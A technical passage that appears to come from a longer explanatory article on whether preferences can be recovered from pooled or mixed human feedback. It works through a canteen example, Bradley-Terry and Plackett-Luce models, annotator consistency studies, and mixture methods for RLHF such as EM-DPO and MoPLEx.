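The comparisons must connect all the options. If a visitor compares soups only with soups and salads only with salads, their answers don't show whether they like soup better than salad. Connecting 50 dishes takes at least 49 comparisons. According to earlier results cited by Wu and colleagues, estimating Bradley-Terry scores accurately for m options takes at least on the order of m comparisons, and on the order of m log m is enough if they are chosen at random.

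Estimating how strong a preference is takes more answers than finding its direction. If a visitor's true scores for two dishes differ by 1, it takes about 80 repeats of that comparison to reduce the standard error to 0.25. Known features reduce the number of answers needed, because a person with three taste weights has only three unknowns however many dishes there are. If most people answer only a few questions, their separate fits will be poor, and grouping similar people is worth the risk of assigning some to the wrong group. Fitting each person separately avoids the need to assume types, but it still assumes that each person has one value model throughout.

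## Can several people be told apart from one inconsistent person?

Suppose the canteen's suggestion box holds 600 slips for soup and 400 for salad, and the manager doesn't know how many people wrote them. At least four explanations fit:

- Several stable people: 60% of visitors always choose soup and 40% always choose salad.
- Errors: everyone prefers soup, but picks salad by mistake 40% of the time. One visitor with this habit could have written every slip.
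- Changing moods: every visitor wants soup on 60% of days and salad on the rest, and always chooses what they want that day.
- A badly worded question: the slip asks which dish is "better". Everyone thinks soup tastes better and salad is healthier, but 60% take "better" to mean tastier and 40% take it to mean healthier.

The explanations differ in what happens when people answer again or the manager changes the wording. The table assumes that visitors don't remember their earlier answers and that, in the first three rows, everyone takes "better" to mean "tastier".

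| Explanation | Soup in the pool | Same answer twice in one sitting | Same answer a month later | Soup in the pool if the slip asks which dish tastes better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several stable people | 60% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Errors | 60% | 52% | 52% | 60% |
| Changing moods | 60% | 100% | 52% | 60% |
| Badly worded question | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Pooled, unlabelled answers can't show whether they came from several people with different tastes or one person whose tastes change with mood. One person who spends 60% of the time in one mood and 40% in another produces the same percentages as two types of people with those tastes and shares. This is true whether the answers are two-way choices, favourites from larger menus or full rankings. Different readings of a question can also produce the same percentages, so pooled answers to one wording can't show whether the variation comes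 from different people, moods or readings.

An analyst can sometimes distinguish errors from the other explanations, but only by assuming a formula for the errors. Under Bradley-Terry, one person's log-odds of choosing dish A over dish C must equal their log-odds of choosing A over B plus their log-odds of choosing B over C, so one person's errors can't explain a pool that breaks this rule. If errors can take any form, a changing mood counts as a kind of error, and the two explanations can't be told apart.

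Linked answers help only if the links cover the right occasions. A form that people fill in at one sitting may sort them by that day's mood instead of by lasting taste. With answers scored +1 and −1, the covariance identity for repeated answers extends to moods:

covariance within one sitting = variance between people + variance between moods

covariance between sittings = variance between people.

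In the mood example, the covariance is 0.96 within a sitting and zero between sittings. This assumes that errors are independent and that moods are unrelated from one sitting to the next, so a mood that lasted for months would look like a stable taste.

Even asking a badly worded question again months later won't reveal the problem if people stick to their own reading of it. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of annotators who rate how "helpful" a reply is. One may take the word to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, and each may apply that reading perfectly consistently. To detect this, the researchers recommend interviewing annotators about how they judge, or checking statistically whether a question works differently in different groups. Changing the wording is another test, but people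 may then be answering a different question.

### One behaviour, many possible preferences

Even complete knowledge of one person's behaviour doesn't settle what that person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner is the procedure that turns a reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's biases and mistakes. Let π stand for what the person would do in every situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if

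p(R) = π.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour. They prove it by choosing a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. A visitor who always takes soup may love soup and choose well, may hate soup and always choose the worst dish, or may want nothing and take soup out of habit. Watching more meals wouldn't help, because the theorem holds even if the observer knows what the visitor would do in every situation.

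One might hope to pick the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. They argue that simplicity favours absurd explanations:

1. Applying p to R gives the behaviour, so the program for a compatible pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone.
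2. Starting from the behaviour, it takes only a little more code to describe someone who wants nothing and acts this way regardless. The same is true of someone whose only reward is for doing whatever they in fact do.
3. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any compatible explanation can be.

An explanation with the opposite reward is also about as simple as the true one. It replaces R with −R, and the planner with one that reverses the sign of any reward before using it. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour stays the same, and the program is only slightly longer.

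These results rest on the mild assumption that operations such as reversing a sign are short in the programming language used, though for any given explanation one could invent a language that expresses it in one character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones, because it must specify how strongly each bias acts in each situation. Their argument for this is qualitative, but they don't need it to show that simplicity fails to select the right explanation, since a tie between a reward function and its opposite is enough.

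### Adding freedom in the number of people

Armstrong and Mindermann consider one person. For pooled answers, the analyst must also decide how many people there are. If p(R) now stands for choice probabilities, and w₁, w₂ and so on for each person's share of the answers, the condition becomes

w₁p₁(R₁) + w₂p₂(R₂) + … = the pooled percentages.

The pooled percentages are consistent with any number of people with any reward functions, because every person's planner could produce those percentages regardless of the reward. The analyst can also assume more people and fewer mistakes, or the reverse, by treating dissenting answers either as another person's preferences or as the same person's mistakes.

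*Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that all annotators share one score s for each item. Annotator u picks A over B with probability F(γ_u(s_A − s_B)), where F is a curve such as the logistic function and γ_u is a positive number that measures the annotator's reliability. The model therefore treats all disagreement as unreliability and rules out differing preferences by assumption. This is reasonable for one of the paper's examples, in which couriers judge how much work a delivery involves, because that question has a right answer.

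If people's tastes differ, the same assumption can hide a minority. In the 60/40 example, the pooled answers of population P also fit a population in which everyone likes spice, but only 20% are reliable and the other 80% have a reliability close to zero. This is essentially population Q reinterpreted, and it leaves out the 40% who dislike spice. Linked answers would reveal the mistake, because someone who likes spice and has positive reliability wouldn't consistently choose the milder dish. But if the model allowed negative reliability, the 40% would fit perfectly as people who like spice and consistently choose against it.

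### What modest assumptions rule out

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. They consider the assumption that people choose well apart from random noise too strong, and the assumption of simplicity alone too weak, but they see plenty of room in between. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person has gone wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about reasonable behaviour that people didn't learn from observation alone.

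A modest assumption of this kind can rule out a great deal. Suppose nobody picks the dish they like less more than a fraction e of the time, where e is below one half. A visitor who chooses soup at nearly every meal must then prefer soup, which excludes the reversed reward function. The assumption also narrows the explanations for pooled answers. If 60% of slips choose soup, the share of visitors who prefer soup must lie between

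(0.6 − e)/(1 − e) and 0.6/(1 − e).

| Highest error rate | Share of visitors who prefer soup |
|---|---|
| 0% | 60% |
| 10% | 55.6% to 66.7% |
| 20% | 50% to 75% |
| 40% | 33.3% to 100% |

Everyone can prefer soup only if the error rate is as high as 40%. But an assumption about how common errors are doesn't help us tell different people from one person in different moods, and it can be false. If visitors usually take whichever dish is nearest the till, even perfectly consistent choices show little about what they like. More specific assumptions can come from psychology. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Owain Evans and colleagues, who inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning.

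### Choosing the number of types

Analysts who accept a formula for errors still have to choose the number of types, K. They can't choose it by likelihood alone (the probability that the fitted model gives to the recorded answers), because the best likelihood never falls as K grows. An extra type can always be identical to an existing one, which leaves the likelihood unchanged.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which Gideon Schwarz published in 1978, adds a penalty for complexity:

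BIC = −2 ln L + k ln N,

where L is the highest likelihood the model can reach, k is the number of unknowns and N is the number of independent records. For linked answers, each person is one record. The analyst chooses the K with the lowest BIC. Another method is held-out prediction, in which the analyst fits each model to part of the data and keeps the one that best predicts the rest.

Neither method can distinguish between explanations that give the same probabilities. A model of two stable types and a model of one person with two moods have the same likelihood, number of unknowns and predictions for new slips. In an anonymous pool, K is therefore the number of patterns of choice, which may come from different people or from one.

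With linked answers and the right formula for errors, the number of types chosen using BIC usually converges to the true number as more people are included, but if the formula is wrong, the estimate can keep rising. Suppose a form asks ten two-way questions, each of them twice, and all visitors are indifferent. They answer each question by tossing a coin the first time, then remember the answer and repeat it. There is only one type, but an analyst who assumes independent errors would expect indifferent visitors to repeat an answer only half the time, so the matching answers would look like firm preferences.

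Two types of visitor, one that always chooses soup and one that always chooses salad, account for the matching answers to the soup question. Splitting each type by its answers to a second question accounts for those answers too. Accounting for all ten questions this way requires 2¹⁰ = 1,024 types.

Each doubling of K doubles the probability of every completed form, which lowers BIC by 2N ln 2, or about 1.39N. But going from K to 2K types also adds 21K unknowns, because each new type has 20 choice probabilities and a share. This raises BIC by 21K ln N. With 1,000 visitors, the higher probabilities lower BIC by 1,386. The added unknowns raise it by 1,161 when going from eight types to 16, so BIC falls overall, but by 2,321 when going from 16 to 32, so it rises. The reduction grows in proportion to N, while the penalty for each unknown grows only with ln N, so more visitors justify more types.

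| Visitors | Approximate number of types with the lowest BIC |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 16 |
| 10,000 | 128 |
| 100,000 | 1,024 |

Visitors who repeat their own earlier answers can be mistaken for distinct types of people. Testing predictions on new visitors won't reveal this mistake, because new visitors also repeat themselves. Testing predictions on each visitor's answers from another month would reveal it, since the supposed types would predict those answers no better than a coin toss. No formula for errors is exactly right, so if the number of types keeps rising as data accumulate, the increase may reflect the formula's flaws more than the population's variety. It may also mean that tastes vary continuously and don't fall into types.

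### How often annotators contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small direct test of self-consistency. Participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions. Only one reply in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants returned three days later and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

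If every participant had a firm preference and made independent errors, 68% agreement would imply an error rate of 20%, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. At that rate, a 60/40 split in the canteen could mean that between 50% and 75% of visitors prefer soup. These figures are only a rough guide. With just ten participants, the difference between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance. Switching to "about the same" also counted as changing an answer. And because everyone judged replies to their own questions, the test doesn't measure how much people disagree with one another about the same pair.

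Ghafouri and colleagues looked for contradictions in PRISM, a data set in which people score chatbot replies. They paired scores that the same person gave to nearly identical prompts, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. Of 683 pairs, 136 (19.9%) were inconsistent. The rate was 54.9% in a robustness check with the same similarity threshold but many more pairs, so it depends heavily on which pairs are included. About half of the 136 inconsistent pairs had different replies, which could justify different scores.

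In 44 cases, the same person had given different scores to the same reply from the same model. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of these, nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about the content. One annotator, for example, gave the same polite response to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In 14 other cases, they thought the annotator had judged on the spot, based on whichever consideration came to mind. One person scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54. These categories are the researchers' interpretations, and a change of mood could produce the same scores. The 44 cases also don't show how common contradictions are, because the researchers selected them for being inconsistent.

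### Why annotators disagree with one another

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement in two data sets for training language models. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five each. The researchers counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different replies, leaving out cases in which everyone was neutral or had only a slight preference. By this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

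The researchers developed a list of ten causes from 100 diverging pairs in each data set. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each, with moderate agreement. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages for the most common ones overlap:

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
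| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in the replies | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The causes they found make this plausible, but don't prove that annotators would stand by their choices. If everyone had the same firm preference about each pair but mistakenly picked the other reply 12% of the time, four annotators would disagree on about 40% of pairs, ignoring ties, which is close to the MultiPref figure. Each annotator would also repeat their own choices about 79% of the time, so asking them again would test whether mistakes explain the disagreement. Disagreements caused by an unclear prompt may not reflect different tastes either, because people may agree once they know what the prompt means.

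*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for stable differences. In the study, 100 people rated how harmful it would be for a chatbot to help with each of 150 requests, on a scale from 0 to 100. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher ratings, while more educated, male or liberal participants tended to give lower ones. Independent errors around one shared opinion wouldn't produce this pattern. However, personal traits and their interactions explained only about 7% of the variation in ratings, compared with 27% for features of the requests. People with different backgrounds may also understand "harmful" differently.

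### Does filtering out inconsistent raters help?

Ghafouri and colleagues used the *PluriHarms* ratings to test what happens when developers remove inconsistent raters. They found that this reverses the majority verdict of harmful or harmless for 18.6% of requests.

The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each rater, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme by the variance expected if that rater's requests were grouped at random. They called raters with a high average ratio inconsistent. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. They then repeatedly drew five raters and took the majority verdict, with 50 as the threshold for harm.

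The detailed results don't clearly support the headline figure. Compared with drawing from all raters, using only consistent raters changed the verdicts on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and using only inconsistent raters changed 11. The headline figure may come from adding these, which gives 28 (18.7%), but that sum includes verdicts that changed when the consistent raters were removed.

A more serious problem with the measure is that nobody in this data set rated the same request twice, so a high ratio doesn't show that raters contradicted themselves. Li and colleagues deliberately included requests ranging from benign to clearly harmful. Someone who judges each request by its details will give varied ratings within a theme, while someone who finds the whole theme alarming will give uniformly high ones. The first rater would look less consistent and more permissive than the second, though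 both might give the same ratings again next month. Removing the first rater could therefore remove a stable point of view from the data. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether filtering would improve a trained model.

Repeating questions would test self-consistency directly. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5% of the questions adds $250 to the cost of a $5,000 project. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator, with at least 20 other questions between a question and its repeat. For someone who gives the same answer 68% of the time, 20 repeats would measure that rate with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. Developers could therefore use repeats to measure how consistent a large group is, but they would have little basis for excluding any one person.

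## What do methods for training on mixed feedback recover in practice?

Most developers who train a language model on mixed feedback fit a single reward model to everyone's answers. That model need not match anyone's value model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in 2023 that, with unlimited data, a single reward model ranks replies by their Borda count. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the data, such as which person is answering.

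In an election, the Borda count gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked lower on each ballot. For chatbot replies, Shirali and colleagues define it as the probability that a random annotator prefers the reply to an alternative drawn at random:

B(y) = Σ D(y′) P(y over y′),

where D(y′) is how often reply y′ appears as an alternative and P is the pooled choice probability.

A short argument shows why the fitted scores follow this order. Suppose the model can give every reply y its own score s(y), and each pair consists of two independent draws from D. At the best fit, each reply's predicted win rate equals its actual win rate, because otherwise a change in its score would improve the fit. Therefore

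B(y) = Σ D(y′) σ(s(y) − s(y′)).

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of s(y) for every reply, so replies with higher Borda counts get higher scores. If everyone shares one value model, people's own scores put the replies in the same order. In a mixed population, the order can differ from the one given by people's average scores.

### How a compromise that few people want can win

Shirali and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally common types of people, who give these scores to summaries of different lengths:

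| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average score, and only type C likes it best, by a small margin. Yet it has the highest Borda count. Types A and C each choose medium over short with probability σ(1), or 73.1%, and type B does so with probability σ(−3), or 4.7%, so medium beats short 50.3% of the time on average. Medium also beats long 50.3% of the time, and short and long split evenly. Type B's preference for short over medium is three times as strong as A's or C's preference for medium, but it moves the choice probability only about twice as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens.

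The fitted score for medium is only 0.013 above the others, although its true average is 0.33 below them. This lead is so small that it would take about 100,000 comparisons between medium and the other lengths to reach twice the standard error. If a language model starts out equally likely to write each length, DPO with a common penalty setting of 0.1 would make it 1.14 times as likely to write a medium summary as a short one. Training on the true average scores would instead make a short summary 28 times as likely as a medium one. In this example, the main effect of the single reward model is to hide the strong preferences for short and long summaries. If people made no errors, medium would win 67% of its comparisons, so its lead would be much larger.

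The Borda count also depends on which alternatives people see. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, there are two equally common types of people. One type scores three replies 6, 1 and 4, and the other scores them 3, 9 and 4, so the second reply has the highest average score. If the first two replies appear equally often, raising the third reply's share of the alternatives from 2% to 4% makes the first reply rank highest by Borda count instead of the second, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data in the same proportions wouldn't correct the result.

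To see how often this could matter, Shirali and colleagues estimated group scores from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew Research Center surveys. Changing how often each option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The survey respondents didn't choose between pairs, so these comparisons are calculated from the estimated scores.

A single reward model can still get most comparisons right. In a further test, Shirali and colleagues replaced the labels in a public set of chatbot comparisons with those of three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model trained on the anonymous labels ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the three types' average score. Training only on labels that all three types agreed on raised this to 93.9%. For DPO, the figures were 67.4% and 71.7%.

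### Expectation-maximisation step by step

To recover several value models instead of one, most methods use expectation-maximisation, the procedure that also sorts driving records by intention. Chidambaram and colleagues adapted it to DPO under the name EM-DPO. It starts with K copies of a language model, one for each supposed type, and gives each type a share of 1/K. It then repeats three steps:

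1. Calculate each annotator's responsibilities, which are the probabilities that the annotator belongs to each type according to the current models.
2. Refit each copy of the language model with DPO, weighting every answer by its annotator's responsibility for that type.
3. Set each type's share to its average responsibility over all annotators.

If η_k is the current share of type k, and P_k(j) is the probability that type k gives annotator i's j-th answer, the responsibility in step 1 is

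γ_ik = η_k Π_j P_k(j) / Σ_l η_l Π_j P_l(j).

The method learns from links through the products, which run over all answers by the same annotator. Step 2 uses the links indirectly, because all of an annotator's answers get the same weights. If each annotator gives only one answer, every product has a single factor and there are no links to use.

In the 60/40 example, suppose the current models match population P and one dish is spicier than the other by 2. If a visitor chooses the spicier dish once, the type that likes spice has a responsibility of 0.917 for that visitor. If the visitor chooses it three times, the responsibility is 0.998.

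Each round raises the likelihood of the recorded answers or leaves it unchanged, provided the refit in step 2 succeeds. The procedure therefore tends to converge, but this doesn't show that its answer is the only one. With one answer per visitor, if the procedure starts at population P, the responsibilities are 0.917 for visitors who chose the spicier dish and 0.169 for those who chose the milder one. Their average across visitors is 0.6, so the share stays at 60%, and the refitted taste weights don't change either. If the procedure starts at population Q, the responsibilities are 0.306 and 0.056, their average is 0.2, and it stays at Q. Both runs converge immediately and fit the data equally well.

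Linking each visitor's answers removes this tie. Suppose the visitors come from P, each answers three times, and the procedure starts at Q. Q's indifferent type starts with a share of 80% and a 50% chance of choosing the spicier dish. After three rounds of the procedure, these estimates have fallen to 60% and 31%, moving toward the true values of 40% and 12%.

Even when only one population fits, expectation-maximisation may not find it. If all K copies start identical with equal shares, every responsibility is 1/K, so the copies all get the same refit and never separate. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore start from a rough grouping of the annotators. They acknowledge that the result is sensitive to this grouping and that the procedure may stop at a saddle point, where the likelihood is level but small steps in some directions would still improve the fit. Running it from several starting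 points can reveal some failures, but the runs could also agree because their starting points were too similar.

### EM-DPO with one answer per user

Chidambaram and colleagues also ran their test with three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites. Each user again gave one answer, picking a favourite from three phrases. The table shows how often the trained models correctly predicted each personality's choices.

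| Method | First of the opposed pair | Second of the opposed pair | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| True personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |
| EM-DPO, three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| EM-DPO, two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Grouping by text, three-way choices | 56.0% | 56.2% | 59.1% |
| Grouping by text, two-way choices | 54.4% | 54.7% | 58.4% |
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |

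Accuracy on the two opposed personalities was 6.9 and 3.4 percentage points higher with three-way choices than with two-way choices, which is the direction the theory predicts. But it was still more than 17 points lower than when the personalities were known. On the third personality, EM-DPO did slightly worse with three-way choices than with two-way choices, and a single DPO model did better than both.

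The improvements may be partly due to chance. Chidambaram and colleagues give no error margins, but their settings list 256 evaluation examples. If they measured each accuracy on 256 examples, its standard error is about 3 percentage points, so neither improvement is clearly larger than the noise. Repeating the experiment with more test data and different starting points would show whether the improvements are real.

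Scoring each personality with its best-fitting model also makes the test easier than recovering the personalities. The test shows whether the set includes a suitable model for each one, but not whether the procedure assigned users correctly or estimated each personality's share of the population correctly. Tuning favoured four models, although the population had only three personalities.

In a second test, each simulated user gave 32 linked answers, so the method had much more data on each user. The users came from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and their answers to poll questions were drawn at the rates observed in their country. For each answer, another option was picked at random and treated as rejected. Average accuracy over the four countries was 73.5% for EM-DPO, 73.0% for a single DPO model and 74.0% for models trained with the countries known. Knowing the countries raised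 accuracy by only about one point over the single model, so this test can't show much about whether EM-DPO found the groups.

EM-DPO produced larger reward margins (score differences in favour of the chosen answers) than the models that were given the countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that it may have found structure within countries. That is possible, but accuracy barely changed, and a model can also increase its margins by becoming more confident without getting more answers right.

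### *MoPLEx* and the invented losers

*MoPLEx* tries to overcome the limits of short rankings by making them longer. Its theoretical argument starts from Zhao and colleagues' result that a mixture of k Plackett-Luce types is not strictly identifiable from rankings of at most 2k − 1 options. Two-way choices are below this limit whenever there is more than one type, so *MoPLEx* concludes that mixtures of Bradley-Terry types can't identify several clusters.

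That conclusion is too broad. The result concerns rankings of one fixed set of options, while two-way choices can cover many pairs from a longer list. With five or more options, two-way choices are enough to identify almost every mixture of two types. The researchers' training procedure failed on synthetic two-way choices even with 100,000 records, but this doesn't prove that the mixtures can't be identified.

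Their method has three parts:

- The base language model writes extra replies to each prompt, and the method places them all below the replies that people ranked, in no particular order.
- Expectation-maximisation fits a Plackett-Luce mixture to these longer rankings. It calculates responsibilities for each ranking separately, so it doesn't use links between different rankings by the same person.
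- To save computing time, the method calculates exact scores for only a few replies and estimates the others from how the scores change with the text's numerical representation.

The researchers prove that the longer rankings identify the mixture if there are at least k extra replies and their scores differ within each type. But the proof uses the probabilities of all possible rankings, including rankings with the extra replies first, which the method never observes because it always puts those replies last. The base model also writes the extra replies without knowing who answered, so two populations that produced the same rankings before the replies were added still do afterwards, and remain indistinguishable.

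However, they can make the method favour one population over the other. In the 60/40 example, suppose visitors choose between a dish of spiciness 2 and one of spiciness 0, and the manager adds an imaginary dish of spiciness 0 in last place on every slip. Under Plackett-Luce, Q now fits the slips better than P by a factor of about 1.2 per slip, even if the visitors came from P. Visitors who dislike spice would usually rank the imaginary mild dish above the spicy one, so putting it last counts as evidence that no such visitors exist. This apparent evidence comes entirely from the manager's assumption.

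The assumption is plausible for many chatbot replies. The researchers scored the extra replies with models trained on each rating criterion, and over 81% scored lower than the existing replies. The assumption may therefore help the language model learn which texts are poor, though it adds no information about how people differ.

The main experiments used two data sets, UltraFeedback and Persona. UltraFeedback has rankings of four replies by helpfulness, honesty, instruction-following and truthfulness, and the researchers treated these four criteria as the types. They selected 3,612 training rankings from cases where the criteria gave different rankings. Persona contains two-way choices for simulated people, and the researchers took 12 demographic profiles from it, with 1,905 training choices. The comparison included two other mixture methods, MaxMin-RLHF and MiCRo.

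| Method | Correct type, UltraFeedback | Correct type, Persona | Correct order, UltraFeedback | Correct order, Persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model | – | – | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MiCRo | 26.6% | 19.6% | 57.7% | 53.2% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 27.2% | 18.4% | 60.6% | 49.8% |
| EM-DPO | 26.9% | 18.3% | 59.3% | 49.6% |
| *MoPLEx* | 70.9% | 57.1% | 75.0% | 76.4% |

*MoPLEx* did far better than the other methods, but its 57.1% accuracy on Persona can't come from the choices alone. A two-way choice has only two possible outcomes, so a rule based only on the choice can pick at most two of the 12 profiles for any given pair. If the profiles are equally common, that rule is right at most 16.7% of the time. The method must therefore have used clues in the prompts or replies, such as wording that fits a particular profile. Such clues are useful, but success with them is little evidence of how well the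 method would work when people with different tastes judge the same ordinary replies.

The figures for predicting the correct order also need caution. According to the description of the test, the method assigns each test ranking to a type by looking at that ranking, then uses the type's model to predict the same ranking. If one model always prefers soup and another always prefers salad, and we choose between them after seeing a visitor's answer, we will always "predict" that answer correctly but may learn nothing about the visitor's next one. This can't be the whole explanation for the advantage, since the researchers describe the same procedure for the other mixtures. A better test would assign people to types using some of their answers and predict the rest.

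The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time on UltraFeedback. Without the extra replies, accuracy fell from 75.0% to 70.7%, and with one model instead of a mixture it fell to 65.5%. Converting the rankings to two-way choices reduced it only to 71.6%, still well above the earlier mixture methods. The longer answer format therefore explains only a small part of the advantage over those methods. On Persona, accuracy was 76.4% with 12 types and 76.7% with 16, so predictive accuracy didn't identify the true number of types.

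### What each method knows about who answered

These methods have similar mathematics but use different evidence about where an answer came from. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) also fits several reward models, but assigns data to one cluster outright instead of dividing them by responsibility. It then trains a language model to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. MiCRo (2025) fits a Bradley-Terry mixture and pulls the shares towards equality. In the 60/40 example, this would favour P over Q, because 60% and 40% are closer to equal than 20% and 80%. The extra losing dish in the earlier calculation favoured Q. The pooled answers were the same in both cases, so an analyst could get either population by changing an assumption that the data can't test.

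*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) describes two methods that calculate a separate responsibility for every two-way choice. Mix-DPO gives each type a fixed share. MoE-DPO uses a small network to set the shares based on the prompt and, if available, details about the user.

A prompt can indicate what kind of task someone is doing without revealing their tastes. It helps to separate programmers from novelists if the two groups write different prompts. But if developers assign prompts to annotators at random, as Chidambaram and colleagues assume, the prompt contains no information about the annotator's type. Two people with opposite tastes who answer the same prompt would get the same weights unless the method also had other information about them.

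Bohne and colleagues tested Mix-DPO on film reviews, with labels from three automatic reward functions for positive sentiment, informativeness and grammar. The three components' average responsibilities for labels of the corresponding kind started at one third and moved to about 0.31, 0.34 and 0.35. The researchers interpret this as specialisation, but the change is very small, and one average fell below the value that would result from ignoring the answer. A single choice between two options often fits several types, so even a good model couldn't assign every choice confidently.

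The mixture still scored better than a single DPO model on sentiment (0.654 against 0.610) and grammar (0.241 against 0.216), but worse on informativeness (0.326 against 0.363). The added flexibility of a mixture can improve a model's output, so these gains don't show that the mixture separated the three sources of labels.

A test of MoE-DPO combined 25,000 comparisons of film reviews with 25,000 of book reviews. A classifier trained to recognise the source of each prompt supplied the starting weights. With further training of the weights, sentiment scores were 0.639 for films and 0.734 for books, compared with 0.603 and 0.648 for a single model. This is evidence that the method can adapt to different tasks when the prompt helps identify them. Both tasks rewarded positive sentiment, so the test didn't involve people with conflicting preferences.

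The table compares these methods with the two uses of linked answers that Shirali and colleagues proposed.

| Method | Answers it treats as sharing one source | Other information about the source |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model or DPO | All answers | None |
| EM-DPO | All answers by one annotator | None |
| *MoPLEx* | One ranking | None beyond the text |
| Mix-DPO | One two-way choice | None beyond the text |
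| MoE-DPO | One two-way choice | The prompt and, optionally, user details |
| DPO corrected for variance | Two answers by one person | None |
| Training on unanimous answers | One answer from each type | The type behind each answer |

Only EM-DPO and the correction for variance use information about which answers came from the same unidentified person. EM-DPO loses this advantage when each user answers only once. It probably didn't have the advantage in the comparison with *MoPLEx* either, because that task treats every ranking as a separate record.

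### Data that could test recovery

These experiments used simulated personalities, country-level polls, rating criteria, demographic profiles or automatic reward functions, and none recovered types from the linked answers of real annotators. Simulations are useful because the true types are known, but those types are usually few and sharply defined, while real people may differ gradually.

Some existing data sets would allow a more realistic test. PRISM records which scores came from the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues could find people who scored the same reply inconsistently. In *PluriHarms*, 100 people each rated 150 requests. By contrast, LM Arena averaged fewer than three votes per user in early 2024, so most of its users would provide little evidence about their type.

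Having several annotators judge each pair of replies, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, is not a substitute for having several answers from each annotator. Four judgments of one pair show how divided people are about it, but without a consistent identifier for each annotator across pairs, they don't show whether the people who disagreed with the majority on one pair also did so on another.

With such identifiers, developers could fit a mixture to some of each person's answers and then predict the answers that the same person gave on a later day. The improvement over a single model would measure how much the types help predict new answers. In population P, when one dish is spicier by 2, always predicting the spicier dish is right 57.6% of the time, and knowing a visitor's three earlier answers raises this to 85%. In population Q, the earlier answers wouldn't improve accuracy, because nobody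 there is more likely to choose the milder dish. But they would improve the predicted probabilities, so the test should also score the probability the model gave to each answer.

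## When does the ambiguity change which preferences a system should serve?

Ambiguity about a population matters for a decision only if two populations that fit the same answers call for different actions. In the 60/40 example, suppose the canteen must serve everyone the same dish, and one dish is spicier than the other by 2. Compared with the milder dish, the spicier one raises a visitor's score by 2 if their taste weight is +1, lowers it by 2 if the weight is −1, and changes nothing if the weight is 0. The average gain is

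in P: 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4

in Q: 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.4.

A manager who wants the highest average score should serve the spicier dish to either population. But this makes 40% of visitors worse off in P and nobody worse off in Q, so a manager with a different aim may need to know which population is in the canteen.

| The manager's rule | Best action in P | Best action in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | Spicier dish | Spicier dish |
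| Side with the larger group among those who have a preference | Spicier dish | Spicier dish |
| Keep the largest regret as small as possible | Each dish half of the time | Spicier dish |
| Serve the spicier dish only if nobody loses by it | Milder dish | Spicier dish |

A visitor's regret is the score their favourite dish would have given them minus the score they got. In P, always serving the same dish leaves some visitors with a regret of 2, whichever dish it is, while alternating between the two gives every visitor an average regret of 1.

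Pooled two-way choices can't guide a manager who follows either of the last two rules, because they don't show whether anyone dislikes spice.

### When even the average is unknown

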